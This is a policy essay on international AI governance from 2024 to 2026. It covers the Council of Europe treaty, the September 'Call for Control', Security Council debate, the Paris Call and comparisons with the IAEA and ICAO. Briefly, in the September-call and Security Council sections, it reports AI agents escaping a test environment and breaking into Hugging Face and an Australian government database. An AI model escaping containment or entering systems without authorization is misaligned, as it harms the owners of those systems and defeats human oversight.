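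The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, though they still had to ratify it. The treaty does not cover national defence, and each party chooses how to apply the principles to private companies. Parties set up their own oversight bodies and report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The arrangement resembles the Convention on Nuclear Safety and probably puts as little pressure on reluctant governments.

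The United States led some of this early diplomacy. In December 2024, Kariuki thanked it on Britain's behalf for its leadership, including the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Two months later, under President Trump, the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, as did Britain.

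The UN then set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The governments first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls this the first time that all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss governing AI. The panel can assess evidence and governments can discuss it at the meeting, but neither the panel nor the meeting can give orders to a government or company.

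### The September call for control

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president responded with an appeal to other leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It went online on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government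 publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

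These requests are weaker than they sound. Only a government can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring one. An institution that enables verification might send inspectors, or might only publish methods for others to use. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would only call a meeting, which is much less than the IAEA's Board can do about a breach. Still, a large group of governments asked for more than a declaration, and their requests included verification.

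### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called a meeting for 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within reach of more people. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

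The company heads asked for more regulation than most governments had offered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, test models to common standards, improve verification and report serious safety incidents to one another (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). Sam Altman, whose company had proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for licensing of frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, and told the Council they could slow down if they chose.

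The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control it, and that he would not stifle its growth (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios saw no reason to pause AI development or restrict it through new global structures, and thought countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*), though he was willing to share best practices.

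The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose binding AI rules on every member at once. But the United States has a veto there, so its current position prevents this.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. However, its statements are not treaties, and it works by consensus, so Britain would need American support even for a non-binding one.

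### China's organization and the channel to Washington

China has been more willing to discuss international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, describes China as the first major power to formally propose such a body (*Should AI Be Organized?*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026).

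A year later Huang was still asking what form the organization should take. His design borrows from both the IAEA and ICAO. States would start with a general treaty and add protocols with stricter duties as they agreed on them, much as the Additional Protocol extended nuclear safeguards. Committees of specialists would write the technical standards, as at ICAO, but the standards would be binding. The organization would also monitor compliance, help settle disputes, and run a fund and a shared pool of computing power for poorer countries. Military AI would need separate treaties. This is one scholar's plan, and China has not committed to admitting outside monitors.

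At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. According to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China risks little by supporting oversight in general while the United States is certain to refuse it. China also did not join the September call, which at least mentioned verification. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat China's diplomacy at the UN as a challenge to the American position in technology.

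When President Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and they scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, say, an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other. But neither government has to let the other check its account of an incident.

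In October, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with several leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's deadline

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) both reproduce the text. Britain, France and Japan, which were not on the September list, signed, as did Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The United States and China did not. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

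The declaration promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of testing tools and results. Companies are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' supervision. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise whistleblowers a safe way to report serious dangers.

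It does not repeat the September request for a new institution, which may help explain why Britain, France and Japan could accept it. Almost four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting but have agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on a binding duty to warn other countries.

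Three days later Britain and Norway published a statement of intent on AI that covers computing power, defence, security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the world had managed dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). On 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot impose that deadline, and a year would be very fast for a treaty.

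### The texts and proposals compared

| Text or proposal | Who makes the rule? | Who is bound? | Who checks? | Who judges a breach? | Who imposes the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nobody; it makes no rules | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States, by treaty | States that ratify | Each party's own oversight body; other parties read its reports | No international judge | National authorities only |
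| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | In Huang's design, member states | In Huang's design, states that join | In Huang's design, the organization | Unsettled; Huang wants a dispute procedure | Unsettled |
| Call for control, September 2026 | Governments, perhaps later a new institution | Nobody yet | Independent evaluators; perhaps the institution | Not stated | Not stated |
| American position at the Security Council, September 2026 | Each country | Whoever national law covers | National bodies | National bodies | National governments |
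| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | The two governments, politically | Neither checks the other | Nobody | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | National authorities | Signatories, politically | National authorities and outside evaluators | National authorities | National authorities |
| Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | States, within a year | Not settled | An independent overseer | Not settled | Not settled |

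The last two columns are the emptiest, and any authority listed in them is national. No text gives an international body the power to find that a state has broken a rule.

### Which parts of the two models have support

Sharing information about incidents has the widest support. The September signatories, the Paris signatories and China all want it, and the United States has accepted it with China. It requires little of governments because they do not have to admit foreign officials. But an AI accident may be easier to hide than a nuclear one. Fallout sets off detectors abroad, but if a model misbehaves inside its developer's own data centre, the developer may be the only one who knows.

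Common standards that national authorities apply, the basis of ICAO's system, also have broad support outside the United States, as does help for countries with few experts. But in the statements covered here, no government supports letting an international council adopt standards by a two-thirds vote or requiring countries to announce where their own rules differ. None proposes ICAO-style audits of national AI regulators either, although the auditors would not need access to any AI models.

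Governments have shown much less support for international inspection of the kind the IAEA carries out. The September call and Guterres's appeal both favour some kind of outside check, but neither specifies a right of entry. Most of the September signatories have few or no frontier developers of their own, so inspection would place little burden on them. The two governments whose data centres matter most have not offered inspectors access to those sites.

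None of the texts contains an international penalty, but the United States already restricts access to AI on its own authority. Its restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users had suddenly lost access, with no say in the decision and no right of appeal. When the United States downgraded Thailand's aviation rating, it applied ICAO standards that Thailand had accepted, whereas no agreed international standard governed the June decision. A country therefore could not have kept its access by regulating AI better.

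### What governments mean by sovereignty

American officials present national control as a matter of both self-government and growth. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026), an under secretary of state, criticises the idea that every country should have its own computers, data and models. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He told a summit in Washington that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

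The United States objects to anyone else sharing its control over AI, not to all government control. Trump has boasted of his administration's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and the June decision showed how far that power reaches.

China also speaks of sovereignty, but directs the argument against the United States. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. It also opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, which fits China's complaint about American chip controls. The sovereignty argument also gives China a reason to resist any proposal for foreign inspections.

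An international institution could give countries that depend on foreign models more control over AI. Huang expects equal votes for all members to give poorer countries some influence. After June, a European government could reasonably think that it had lost more independence to a decision in Washington than it would to an agency where it had a vote.

The American argument is strongest against a global body that could halt a country's AI development, because voters in that country could not remove the officials who ran it. It is much weaker against an arrangement like ICAO's, in which Congress would still write the law and the United States could file a difference from any standard it disliked. The United States has accepted those terms for its airlines since the 1940s. Kratsios's objection to new global structures is broad enough to cover an ICAO-style arrangement for AI too, and the only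 alternative he offered the Security Council was shared best practices.
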